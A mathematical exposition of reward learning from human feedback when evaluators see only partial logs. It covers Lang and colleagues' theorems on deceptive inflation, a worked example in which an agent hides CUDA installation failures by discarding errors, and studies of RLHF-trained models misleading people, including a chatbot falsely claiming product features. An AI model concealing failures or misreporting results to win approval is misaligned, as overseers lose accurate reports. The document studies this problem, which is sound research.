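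In the installation example, let $r$ be the penalty for concealing a failure, and let $p_H$ be the human's suspicion, the probability they give to a concealed failure when the log shows only a driver confirmation. They score that log at $1 - p_H(5 + r)$, and an open failure at −4. The two ways of trying CUDA look identical when it installs, so discarding errors looks better than trying openly whenever

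$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure the agent hid a failure still scores the log at −3.8, so hiding the failure looks better than admitting it. The chance of a successful installation does not affect the threshold.

The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which its observation return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the observation return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Their averages under a policy $\pi$ are $\overline E^+(\pi)$ and $\overline E^-(\pi)$, respectively. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. Neither definition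 depends on what the agent intends.

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues assumes deterministic observations. If a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes apparent value but is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ that does not maximize apparent value.

The proof is short. On every trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals observation return minus true return. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

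$$\overline E^+(\pi) - \overline E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better to the human but has a lower true value, so the left-hand side must be larger too. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a better appearance is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

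When CUDA installs half the time, $r = 1$ and the suspicion is 0.5, trying CUDA openly is worth 3.5 and looks worth the same to the evaluator. Discarding errors is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. Overjustification occurs if CUDA installs only one time in ten and the suspicion is 0.9. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But the evaluator scores that log at −4.4, so the naive learner tries CUDA openly, for a true return of −2.5, and the evaluator can tell from the log that it hid nothing.

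The agent can also conceal things that it did not cause. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose $a$ has reward −1, $b$ has reward 1 and $c$ has reward 0. An agent that starts in $a$ does best to go through $b$, for a return of −0.5 instead of −1, but the human can then tell from the log "ooc" that the episode started in $a$. If the agent goes straight to $c$, the log is "occ", and the episode might have started in $b$. The naive learner goes straight to $c$ because the human scores "occ" at −0.11.

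Judging the logs differently would not always help. Lang and colleagues describe three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ and $c$ share a log and $c$ is the best but occasionally lands in $a$. The agent picks $b$ if the human favours the shared log, because $b$ produces it every time, and picks $a$ if the human favours the log of $a$. It therefore never picks $c$ when the human strictly prefers one log to the other. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

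### A learner with the right model

Would a learner that knows $\mathbf B$ reject the naive learner's answer? Not necessarily. Assume that the human only believes in trajectories that could have produced the log. All of these have the same observation return, namely the log's score, so averaging over them gives that score again:

$$\mathbf B\, G_{\text{obs}} = \mathbf B\, G$$

The observation return therefore fits the comparisons perfectly, even under the correct model. The aware learner can rule it out only if no reward function on states produces it.

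In the installation example, some reward function does produce it. The ambiguity there has two directions, provided that the human is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one with only a driver confirmation. One direction moves reward between the two kinds of successful installation. The other raises the reward of a concealed failure by some amount, and makes up for it in the rewards of the other states. With a suspicion of 0.5, moving 12 units in this direction raises the reward of a concealed failure by 12, lowers that of the start by 6, and raises those of an open failure and of both kinds of success by 6. The returns change like this when $r = 1$ and CUDA installs half the time:

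| | True reward | Moved 6 units | Moved 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return if CUDA succeeds | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Return of stopping after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Return of an open failure | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Return of a concealed failure | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Human's score for "driver confirmation only" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Value of trying CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Value of trying CUDA and discarding errors | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

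The middle column is the observation return. At 12 units, the returns for stopping and concealed failure are swapped. The human makes the same comparisons in all three columns, but discarding errors is optimal in the last two.

A move of more than 2 units makes discarding errors the best policy. A move of more than 5 units the other way makes stopping the best policy. Beyond 36 units, the best policy is to skip the drivers, so that CUDA is certain to fail, and to conceal the failure.

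An aware learner can even do worse than a naive one. In Example C.29 of Lang and colleagues, an agent picks $a$, $b$ or $c$, and the human recognises $c$ but cannot tell $a$ from $b$. The true rewards of $a$ and $b$ are equal, and $c$ has a higher reward. Suppose the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 0 and 1, and the human thinks $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. The naive learner assigns the same reward to $a$ and $b$ because they look the same, which happens to be correct, so it picks $c$. The aware learner can infer only that the rewards of $a$ and $b$ average 0. If it assigns 2 to $a$ and −2 to $b$, it picks $a$.

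### The two learners compared

Lang and colleagues tested both learners on a synthetic human, a program that chooses exactly as the model predicts. They used the installation example and a similar one in which the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so it looks the same as not trying. The agent can switch on verbose logging to show that it succeeded, but the human dislikes the extra output.

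They trained the learners on 28 pairs of trajectories with the exact choice probabilities, so sampling error played no part. Each learner fitted one reward per state by logistic regression. Value iteration, a method for computing the best policy under a known reward function, then turned the rewards into behaviour. All penalties were 1. Each combination of learner and setting ended with the same policy in all ten training runs:

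| Setting | Best policy | Naive learner | Aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success chance 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Try openly | Discards errors | Discards errors |
| CUDA, success chance 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Stop | Tries openly | Stops |
| NumPy, success chance 0.5, human 90% sure that silence means success | Default logging | Stops | Default logging |
| NumPy, success chance 0.5, human 10% sure that silence means success | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

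The aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the naive learner found it in none. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so a learner with a correct model and exact data had to succeed. Both CUDA settings are ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute the aware learner's failure in one of them to the ambiguity and its success in the other to luck.

The luck may come from the optimizer. Plain gradient descent that starts with all rewards at zero ends at the feedback-compatible reward function with the smallest sum of squares. If the human thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, this function depends on the human's suspicion as follows. With a suspicion of 0.5, it lies 3.8 units along the ambiguous direction and assigns −3.1 to a concealed failure and −4 to an open one, so the learner discards errors. With a suspicion of 0.9, it lies 1.2 units in the opposite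 direction and assigns 2.0 to stopping, so the learner stops. Both choices match the experiment. This is only a possible explanation, because Lang and colleagues used a different optimizer, Adam, which need not end at the smallest solution. But it shows how a rule unrelated to honesty can determine whether the agent hides its errors.

For the naive learner, they also varied the suspicion and the penalty. In the CUDA example, its behaviour switched exactly where the formula $5/(5+r)$ predicts. In the NumPy example, four cases differed from the prediction, perhaps because no reward function on states reproduces the observation return there, so a learner with one reward per state can only approximate it.

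### Choosing among compatible rewards

Researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations have often been able to ignore the choice among compatible reward functions. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), they have either used margin maximization, a heuristic that favours reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, or let the optimizer break ties arbitrarily. Either method is harmless if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, because every compatible reward function serves that aim equally well. The choice matters in the installation example because the compatible reward functions recommend different policies.

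*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes using the centroid, or average, of the compatible reward functions. There is a good argument for this, since a policy's value is linear in the rewards, which makes the policy with the highest expected value the best one for the average reward function. But the average depends on a prior over reward functions. If the prior for each state's reward is the same independent bell curve centred on zero, the average is exactly the smallest reward function above, and the best policy for it discards errors when the suspicion is 0.5.

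A prior that included some knowledge of human values would do better. If it specified that a concealed failure is never better than an open one, and that a successful installation is worth the same with either command, discarding errors could never beat trying openly. Someone has to supply this knowledge, because the comparisons don't contain it. The naive learner also relies on an assumption of this kind, that trajectories with the same log are equally good, which holds in Example C.29 but not in the installation example.

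Lang and colleagues also raise the option of a cautious learner. Suppose the learner judges each policy by its worst value under any compatible reward function. Once the drivers are installed, every fixed choice in the installation example can be arbitrarily bad, including trying openly, because the reward for an openly logged success is ambiguous. The learner can do better by randomizing. With a suspicion of 0.5, even odds of success, and a human who thinks both kinds of success are equally likely, the safest policy is to try openly 40% of the time, discard errors 40% of the time, and stop 20% of the time. The unknown amounts then cancel, which guarantees a value of 2.8.

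These proportions make the human's beliefs correct. Half of the logs with only a driver confirmation now come from concealed failures, as the human suspects. The cautious learner therefore discards errors because the human expects it to, which is an undesirable result. If it also knew that success is worth the same either way, trying openly would guarantee a value of 3.5 and be the cautious choice. Worst-case reasoning works here only after some knowledge of values has narrowed the set of reward functions.

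Showing the human more is the most direct remedy, and a few cases can be enough. If the evaluator could sometimes see the errors that the agent discarded, repeated comparisons with open failures would reveal a difference in return of 1, ruling out every move along the direction in the table. Comparing full observations of the two kinds of successful installation would resolve the ambiguity along the other direction. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing full observations, which take more effort to collect, with partial ones. The full observations are most useful for trajectories whose returns decide which policy is best. They also suggest letting the human ask the AI what happened, although nobody yet has a reliable way to get true answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models specified by hand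 do not transfer to open-ended tasks, and instead train a monitor that reads the full trajectory and reports deception.

Lang and Forré propose almost the opposite, restricting the reward model's training inputs to what the human saw. The model then no longer learns to assign the human's mistaken scores to full trajectories. In theory, it could later score full trajectories well, but that depends on how it generalizes from logs to a kind of data that was absent from its training.

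### Evidence from people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real evaluators get misled in this way. They gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared models before and after RLHF in three set-ups. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. People accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%, and in one version of the question-answering task they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%.

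Deceptive inflation would produce that pattern, but the training behind it is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The results of the other experiments may still be correct, but the figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF until someone repeats those experiments with the bugs fixed. The evaluators also had access to the whole passage or program and lacked only time. In the theory, one could treat the parts they had no time to read as unobserved, but Wen and colleagues did not record which parts those were.

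*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the theory, because its evaluators could not see information that mattered. The study trained shopping chatbots that could read a table of product features hidden from the shopper. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model played the shopper and gave both sets of ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's true utility fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper required.

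Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people. Straight after the conversation, satisfaction was similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once people learned whether their purchase met their requirements, satisfaction was 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the other. People who used the first chatbot regretted their decision 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the second, and their true utility, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.16 compared with 0.43.

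This supports the claim that training on judgements from someone with a partial view can reward creating a false impression. It also supports fuller observation as a remedy, since an evaluator who waits for the outcome has more information. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome helps, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

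This example does not match the theory exactly, because the chatbot itself wrote the shopper's evidence, a case that Lang and colleagues exclude. Liang and colleagues also did not train an aware learner, which would have kept the immediate ratings and corrected for the shopper's beliefs. Neither they nor Wen and colleagues estimated a belief operator for their evaluators, so their results cannot test the suspicion threshold or show how much ambiguity would remain after such a correction.

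## When the learner does not know what the human saw or believed

The aware learner knew which log the human was looking at and what the human believed after seeing it. In practice it may know neither. If it doesn't know the log, it needs more data but can often still infer the reward function. Not knowing the belief is worse, because a different belief combined with a different reward function can produce exactly the same choices.

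### Choices averaged over unseen logs

If software produces the log, it can pass a copy to the learner. But if the human watches a robot from across a room, the learner knows only how likely each observation was. Suppose it still has a full record of both trajectories. The frequency with which the human prefers one to the other is then an average over everything they might have seen:

$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s') = \sum_{\vec o,\, \vec o'} P(\vec o \mid \vec s)\, P(\vec o' \mid \vec s')\, P(\vec o \succ \vec o')$$

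Lang and colleagues show that the learner can undo this averaging if the columns of $\mathbf O$ are linearly independent. The right-hand side is linear in the choice probabilities for logs, with matrix $\mathbf O \otimes \mathbf O$ (the Kronecker product). The columns of this matrix are then also linearly independent, by the same argument as for successive time steps, so the learner can recover $P(\vec o \succ \vec o')$ for every pair of logs. If the ambiguity also contains only zero, the choices between trajectories determine the return function up to a constant (Theorem C.9).

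Independent columns are a different requirement from independent rows, which ensure that a Bayesian human's belief operator loses nothing:

| How trajectories produce logs | Columns of $\mathbf O$ | Rows of $\mathbf O$ |
|---|---|---|
| One log each, some logs shared | Independent | Dependent |
| As many logs as trajectories, $\mathbf O$ invertible | Independent | Independent |
| More logs than trajectories | Dependent | Can be independent |
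| The three states of Remark C.15 | Dependent | Dependent |

If each trajectory produces exactly one log, the learner can work out the log from the trajectory. Its only problem is then that the human cannot tell some trajectories apart.

The two-state channel of Example C.30 meets both requirements. The agent picks $a$ (reward −1) or $b$ (reward 2), the observation indicates the right option two times out of three, and $\beta = 1$. The human scores the two observations at 0 and 1, and so prefers the one that suggests $b$ with probability $p = 0.731$. The learner knows only that the agent picked $b$ in one episode and $a$ in the other:

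| What the human saw | Probability | Chance that they choose the $b$ episode |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct observations | 4/9 | $p$ |
| Two wrong observations | 1/9 | $1 - p$ |
| The same observation twice | 4/9 | 1/2 |

On average, the human chooses the $b$ episode with probability $(p + 1)/3 = 0.577$. The learner solves this for $p = 3 \times 0.577 - 1 = 0.731$. It then recovers the difference in reward as it would if it knew the log, and gets the correct value, 3.

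A naive learner would infer a reward difference of $\ln(0.577/0.423) = 0.31$. That doesn't even match the difference in observation return, 1/3, because each option can produce either observation.

Not knowing the log also makes the result more sensitive to sampling error. If the measured frequency is one percentage point too high, the learner infers a difference of 3.47 instead of 3. If the learner knew the log, it would infer 3.15 with the same error.

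Independent columns are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the agent picks $a$ or $b$ and the human, a Bayesian who considers both possible, sees one of many observations. There are more columns than rows, so the columns are dependent. But if two observations lead to different beliefs, the one that makes the human think $b$ more likely is also relatively more likely to come from $b$. Raising the reward of $b$ makes the human choose that observation more often, and so choose the $b$ episode more often. How often the human chooses the $b$ episode rises steadily with the difference in reward between $b$ and $a$, so it determines that difference.

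### A slightly wrong belief matrix

Suppose the learner knows the logs but uses $\mathbf B + \Delta$ instead of the true belief operator $\mathbf B$. Theorem C.23 of Lang and colleagues bounds the resulting error. The norm of a vector here is its Euclidean length, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

Let $\mathbf B_r$ be the belief operator restricted to time-separable return functions, and assume that the ambiguity contains only zero. The learner infers the time-separable return function $\tilde G$ whose scores under $\mathbf B + \Delta$ are closest to the true scores $\mathbf B G$. Write

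$$X = \big\|(\mathbf B_r^{\mathsf T} \mathbf B_r)^{-1}\big\|, \qquad Y = \|\mathbf B_r\|$$

If $\|\Delta\| \le \rho$, where $\rho$ satisfies

$$\rho \le Y \quad \text{and} \quad \rho \le -Y + \sqrt{Y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2X}},$$

then

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\, \|G\|\, Q(X, Y), \qquad Q(X,Y) = XY(12XY^2 + 1)$$

The bound is proportional to $\rho$, so halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves the bound. It is also proportional to $\|G\|$, since doubling all returns doubles the error. $Y$ is the largest factor by which the belief operator can multiply the length of a time-separable return function, and $X = 1/s^2$, where $s$ is the smallest such factor. When $s$ is small, some large difference in returns has little effect on the human's scores, so the learner has to magnify those scores, along with any error. The product $XY^2 = (Y/s)^2$ is large when the belief operator shrinks some differences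 much more than others.

The second condition requires $\rho$ to be less than $s$, because an error as large as $s$ could turn the assumed matrix into one that loses information, leaving the learner without a unique answer.

The same bound applies to the error in every policy's value, since an average error cannot exceed the largest error on any trajectory. A policy that is best under $\tilde G$ therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the bound, because the learner may overrate that policy by up to the bound and underrate the truly best one by as much.

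In the two-state channel, suppose the learner assumes an accuracy of 0.65 when the truth is 2/3. From the true scores of 0 and 1, it infers

$$\frac{1}{0.3} \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.35 \\ -0.35 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -1.17 \\ 2.17 \end{pmatrix}$$

instead of −1 and 2, an error of length 0.24. Here $\|\Delta\| = 1/30$, or 0.033, but the second condition allows only 0.027, so Theorem C.23 does not apply. Remark C.24 gives a simpler bound for an invertible $\mathbf B$, valid whenever $\rho \le 1/(2\|\mathbf B^{-1}\|)$, which is 1/6 here:

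$$2\rho\, \|\mathbf B\|\, \|G\|\, \|\mathbf B^{-1}\|^2 = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{30} \times 1 \times \sqrt 5 \times 9 \approx 1.34$$

This is more than five times the actual error. Theorem C.23 gives a much looser bound. If the learner assumes 0.655, the theorem applies and gives a bound of 51, while the actual error is 0.16. The theorem guarantees that the error goes to zero as the assumed beliefs approach the true ones, but it is little help in estimating the error in a particular case.

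The value $\|\mathbf B^{-1}\| = 3$ comes from the accuracy of the channel. With accuracy $q$ above 1/2, $\mathbf B$ leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged and multiplies $(1, -1)$ by $2q - 1$. Its inverse multiplies $(1, -1)$ by $1/(2q-1)$, which is therefore its norm. A learner that assumes accuracy $q'$ infers a reward difference of $3(2q-1)/(2q'-1)$. The table shows what happens when $q'$ is always 1/60 too low:

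| True accuracy $q$ | Norm of $\mathbf B^{-1}$ | Inferred difference (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.52 | 25 | 18 |
| 0.51 | 50 | −4.5 |

When the observation is nearly uninformative, a tiny mistake about its accuracy can reverse the ranking. In the last row, the learner assumes that the observation is wrong slightly more often than right.

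A mistake about the policy prior can have the same effect. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$, let the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ be −1, 1 and 0, and let the human's mean $\lambda$ be 0.5. The human scores "ooc" at −0.5, "occ" at −0.11 and "ccc" at 0. A learner that assumes a mean of $m$ sets the belief in $bcc$ after "occ" at $0.2/(0.2 + 0.5m)$ and solves for the two unknown rewards:

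| Assumed mean $\lambda$ | Inferred $R(a)$ | Inferred $R(b)$ | Recommended move from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | −1 | 1 | To $b$ |
| 0.6 | −1.44 | 1.89 | To $b$ |
| 0.7 | −2.78 | 4.56 | To $b$ |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | −6.11 | To $c$ |

At $m = 0.8$, the assumed belief operator has a nonzero ambiguity, and the signs reverse on the other side of that value. The learner cannot detect this from the comparisons, because the rewards in every row fit them perfectly.

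Long episodes raise a further question, which is whether errors in the belief build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that estimates the transition and observation probabilities from data and uses them to track the hidden state. Each update adds some error. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error in the belief after $t$ steps is at most

$$c\, \frac{1 - \alpha^t}{1 - \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

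where $c$ bounds the error added in one step. The number $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the error never exceeds $2c$, however long the episode.

For observations with an accuracy of 2/3, $\kappa_\Phi$ is 2/3, so $\alpha = 2(1 - \kappa_P)$ and the guarantee requires $\kappa_P$ to be above 1/2. This means that the environment's next state must depend only weakly on its current one. Less informative observations make $\alpha$ smaller, which helps keep belief errors from building up, but they also magnify the effect of any such error on the inferred rewards. More comparisons reduce part of Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the reward error, but not the part due to wrong beliefs.

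### When the belief is entirely unknown

In the three-state example, someone with a mean $\lambda$ of 0.9 and rewards of 2.56 for $a$ and −6.11 for $b$ makes the same comparisons as someone with a mean of 0.5 and rewards of −1 and 1. Both know the environment and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first wants an agent in $a$ to avoid $b$ and the second wants it to go through $b$, but a learner that knows neither their beliefs nor their values cannot tell them apart.

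Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and represents all of the person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The same argument applies to comparisons if the behaviour is a table of choice probabilities.

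A planner that ignores the person's values seems contrived, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some useless explanations are hardly more complex than the behaviour:

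- The person values nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. This last step is plausible but not proven, and such comparisons of length depend on the programming language. Another of their results does not require this step. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the negated reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The change takes only a short instruction, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

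The two-state channel has a similar pair. A human who has rewards of 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$ and thinks the observation is wrong two times out of three also scores the observations at 0 and 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, whose strong hand loses only if Bob holds both remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. When Alice calls, she may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. The second explanation reverses both her values and her belief about who will win, but the action is the same. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could show which explanation is right, but only if the learner assumes that her aims stay the same and that she then pursues them sensibly.

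Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. These assumptions are about a person's values or reasoning, and they cannot be learned from observation alone. One might object to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They answer that people must share some normative assumptions.

Lang and colleagues cite this result and avoid the problem by assuming that the learner knows the human's belief and choice rule. A weaker assumption is sometimes enough to learn something about the reward. Suppose the learner in the two-state channel knows how accurate the observations are and that the human uses Bayes' rule, but doesn't know the human's prior. If the human prefers the observation that suggests $b$, then $b$ must have the higher reward under any prior that doesn't rule out either option. The size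 of the difference remains unknown, because it is 3 if the prior for $b$ is 0.5 and 7.7 if the prior is 0.1. In the three-state example, the same assumption doesn't even determine which of $a$ and $b$ is better.

Skalse and Abate study how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for learning from demonstrations. For each standard model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator's behaviour can depart from it before the learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Whether a conclusion counts as wrong depends on the intended use of the reward. In the two-state channel, assuming an accuracy of 0.65 is harmless if the aim is to pick the better option. In the three-state example, assuming a mean of 0.6 is harmless for choosing the move from $a$, but assuming 0.9 is not.

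Skalse and Abate also intend their tools for new models of behaviour, so one could use them to analyse wrong beliefs about hidden events. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

### Finding out what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues suggest specifying the policy prior by hand or training a model to predict the human's beliefs. Training such a model requires data that distinguish the human's beliefs from their values, which comparisons of logs do not generally provide.

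Comparisons of fully visible episodes could help the learner infer what the human believed. Suppose the human in the three-state example compares some complete trajectories, which show that the rewards of $a$ and $b$ are −1 and 1 relative to $c$. The same human then scores "occ" at −0.11 relative to "ccc". If $w$ is the probability they assign to $bcc$ after seeing "occ", then $-(1-w) + w = -0.11$, so $w = 0.44$ and the mean of their policy prior is 0.5. This is like watching Alice play with Bob's cards face up, and it needs the same kind of normative assumption. The method would fail if $a$ and $b$ had equal rewards, because the score would not depend on the belief. If $k$ trajectories share a log, the score gives only one equation for $k - 1$ unknown probabilities.

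Researchers could also ask evaluators what they believe, such as how likely it is that an agent hid a failure. This is easy for a single event but not for thousands of trajectories, and the probabilities people state may differ from those that guide their choices.

According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a method that first learns a model of human reasoning from data and then uses it to infer values, and concluded that it faces significant practical difficulties. Zolnouri and Cayci point to neural networks that learn to map a history of observations and actions directly to a belief. Their analysis of the reward error applies to any such method whose average error has a known bound. But these networks learn what a well-informed observer would believe, which may not be what a particular evaluator believes.

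Another approach is to change the evaluators to fit the learner's model of them. Lang and Forré mention work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) on influencing people to choose as a learner's model assumes. One could try the same with beliefs, for example by telling evaluators how often agents hide failures. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent evaluators' beliefs about features.

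### When the human learns about the policy

Evaluators who remember earlier episodes will revise their prior over policies. This can help the learner if it knows how the belief changed. Lang and colleagues assume a fixed belief, but one can apply their theorem to each stage separately and combine the results, as in the following derivation.

Suppose the human's values stay the same while the belief operator changes from $\mathbf B_1$ to $\mathbf B_2$, and the human compares logs only within a stage. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the ambiguities at the two stages. By the theorem, a change in the return function goes undetected at a stage exactly when it is a member of that stage's ambiguity plus a constant. To go undetected throughout, it must be of this form at both stages, so the set of undetectable changes is

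$$(A_1 + \text{constants}) \cap (A_2 + \text{constants})$$

This set is never larger than the set for either stage alone.

In Example C.31, the human recognises $b$ but sees both $a$ and $c$ as "o". Let their belief that "o" means $a$ be 0.5 at first and 0.8 later. Let $R'$ be an undetectable change, with a constant subtracted so that $R'(b) = 0$. Then

$$0.5R'(a) + 0.5R'(c) = 0, \qquad 0.8R'(a) + 0.2R'(c) = 0$$

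The only solution is $R'(a) = R'(c) = 0$, so the two stages determine the rewards up to a constant. For example, if the true rewards for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −10, 5 and 2, the human scores "o" 9 below $b$ in the first stage and 12.6 below $b$ in the second. Only the true rewards, up to that constant, fit both differences.

This works the same way as combining two evaluators with different beliefs, but it requires one evaluator's values to stay the same over time instead of requiring two people to share the same values.

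In theory, any two different beliefs $w_1$ and $w_2$ in $a$ would be enough, because the determinant of the two equations is $w_1 - w_2$. But if the beliefs are close, small errors in the measured scores become large errors in the rewards. If $k$ trajectories share a log, each stage adds one equation, so separating them by changes in belief alone takes at least $k$ stages with linearly independent beliefs. A stage adds no independent equation if what the human learns does not change the odds between those trajectories.

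Remembering a single episode is sometimes enough to remove the ambiguity. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.8$, a human whose mean $\lambda$ is 0.5 cannot reveal the returns of $acc$ and $bcc$ separately. After seeing one "occ", the same human assigns $bcc$ a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.44 in the next "occ" episode. The ambiguity then contains only zero, so further comparisons made with this belief determine all the returns up to a constant.

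All this depends on modelling the change correctly. Suppose the learner in Example C.31 knows that the first belief in $a$ is 0.5 but is wrong about the second:

| Assumed second belief in $a$ | Inferred $R(a)$ relative to $b$ | Inferred $R(c)$ relative to $b$ | Option it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | −15 | −3 | $b$ |
| 0.55 | −45 | 27 | $c$ |
| 0.4 | 9 | −27 | $a$ |
| 0.2 | −3 | −15 | $b$ |

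If the learner underestimates how much the human has learned and assumes a belief between 0.5 and 0.7, it picks $c$. If it assumes a belief between 0.3 and 0.5, it picks $a$, the worst option. If it assumes 0.2, it swaps the rewards of $a$ and $c$, which does no harm as long as $b$ is available.

A learner that assumes no change at all cannot fit both scores with the same rewards, and this conflict could alert it to the problem. But the conflict disappears if the learner pools equal numbers of comparisons from the two stages. With $\beta = 0.2$, the human chooses $b$ 86% of the time in the first stage and 93% in the second, or 89% overall. The learner then infers that $a$ and $c$ average about 10.5 below $b$ instead of 9, mistaking a change in what the human expects of the agent for a stronger dislike of $a$ and $c$.

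## When people judge features instead of whole trajectories

The belief operator contains a probability for every trajectory given every log, which is too many for any evaluator to keep in mind. Lang and Forré therefore develop a theory of feedback based on the human's beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand grasped the ball. Most of the linear algebra still applies, and the human no longer has to reason by Bayes' rule or think about trajectories.

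### Human belief models

A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of *features*, the aspects of behaviour that the human's judgement depends on
- a vector $\mathbf f(\vec s)$ for each trajectory, which gives the true strength of every feature
- a vector $\mathbf e(\vec o)$ for each observation, which gives the strengths the human believes in after seeing it
- a set $V$ of admissible reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every feature

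A strength can be a count, a degree or a probability. $V$ is a linear space, so sums and multiples of admissible reward functions are also admissible. Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix with the vectors $\mathbf f(\vec s)$ as its rows, and $\mathbf E$ the matrix with the vectors $\mathbf e(\vec o)$ as its rows. If the human's reward function is $R$, then

$$G = \Lambda R, \qquad \text{the human's scores} = \mathbf E R$$

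The human applies the same rewards to what they believe happened as they would to what really happened, so errors enter only through $\mathbf e$. These errors can occur even when the observation contains the whole episode, as when a programmer reads every line of a program and still misunderstands it.

The model assumes that value adds up over features. If someone likes jokes and dislikes cruelty, but hates cruel jokes more than the two rewards together imply, "cruel joke" has to be a feature of its own.

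### The ambiguity formula

Suppose the learner knows $\Lambda$, $\mathbf E$ and $V$, and receives the human's exact scores. Let $R$ be the true reward function and $\tilde R$ another admissible one that gives the same scores.

1. Equal scores mean that $\mathbf E \tilde R = \mathbf E R$, so the difference $R' = \tilde R - R$ is in the null space of $\mathbf E$.
2. $V$ is a linear space, so $R'$ is also in $V$.
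3. The two return functions differ by $\Lambda \tilde R - \Lambda R = \Lambda R'$.

Conversely, adding any member of $V$ that $\mathbf E$ sends to zero leaves the scores unchanged. The return functions that fit the feedback are therefore $G$ plus any member of

$$\Lambda\big(\text{null}(\mathbf E) \cap V\big)$$

This set is the ambiguity of the belief model.

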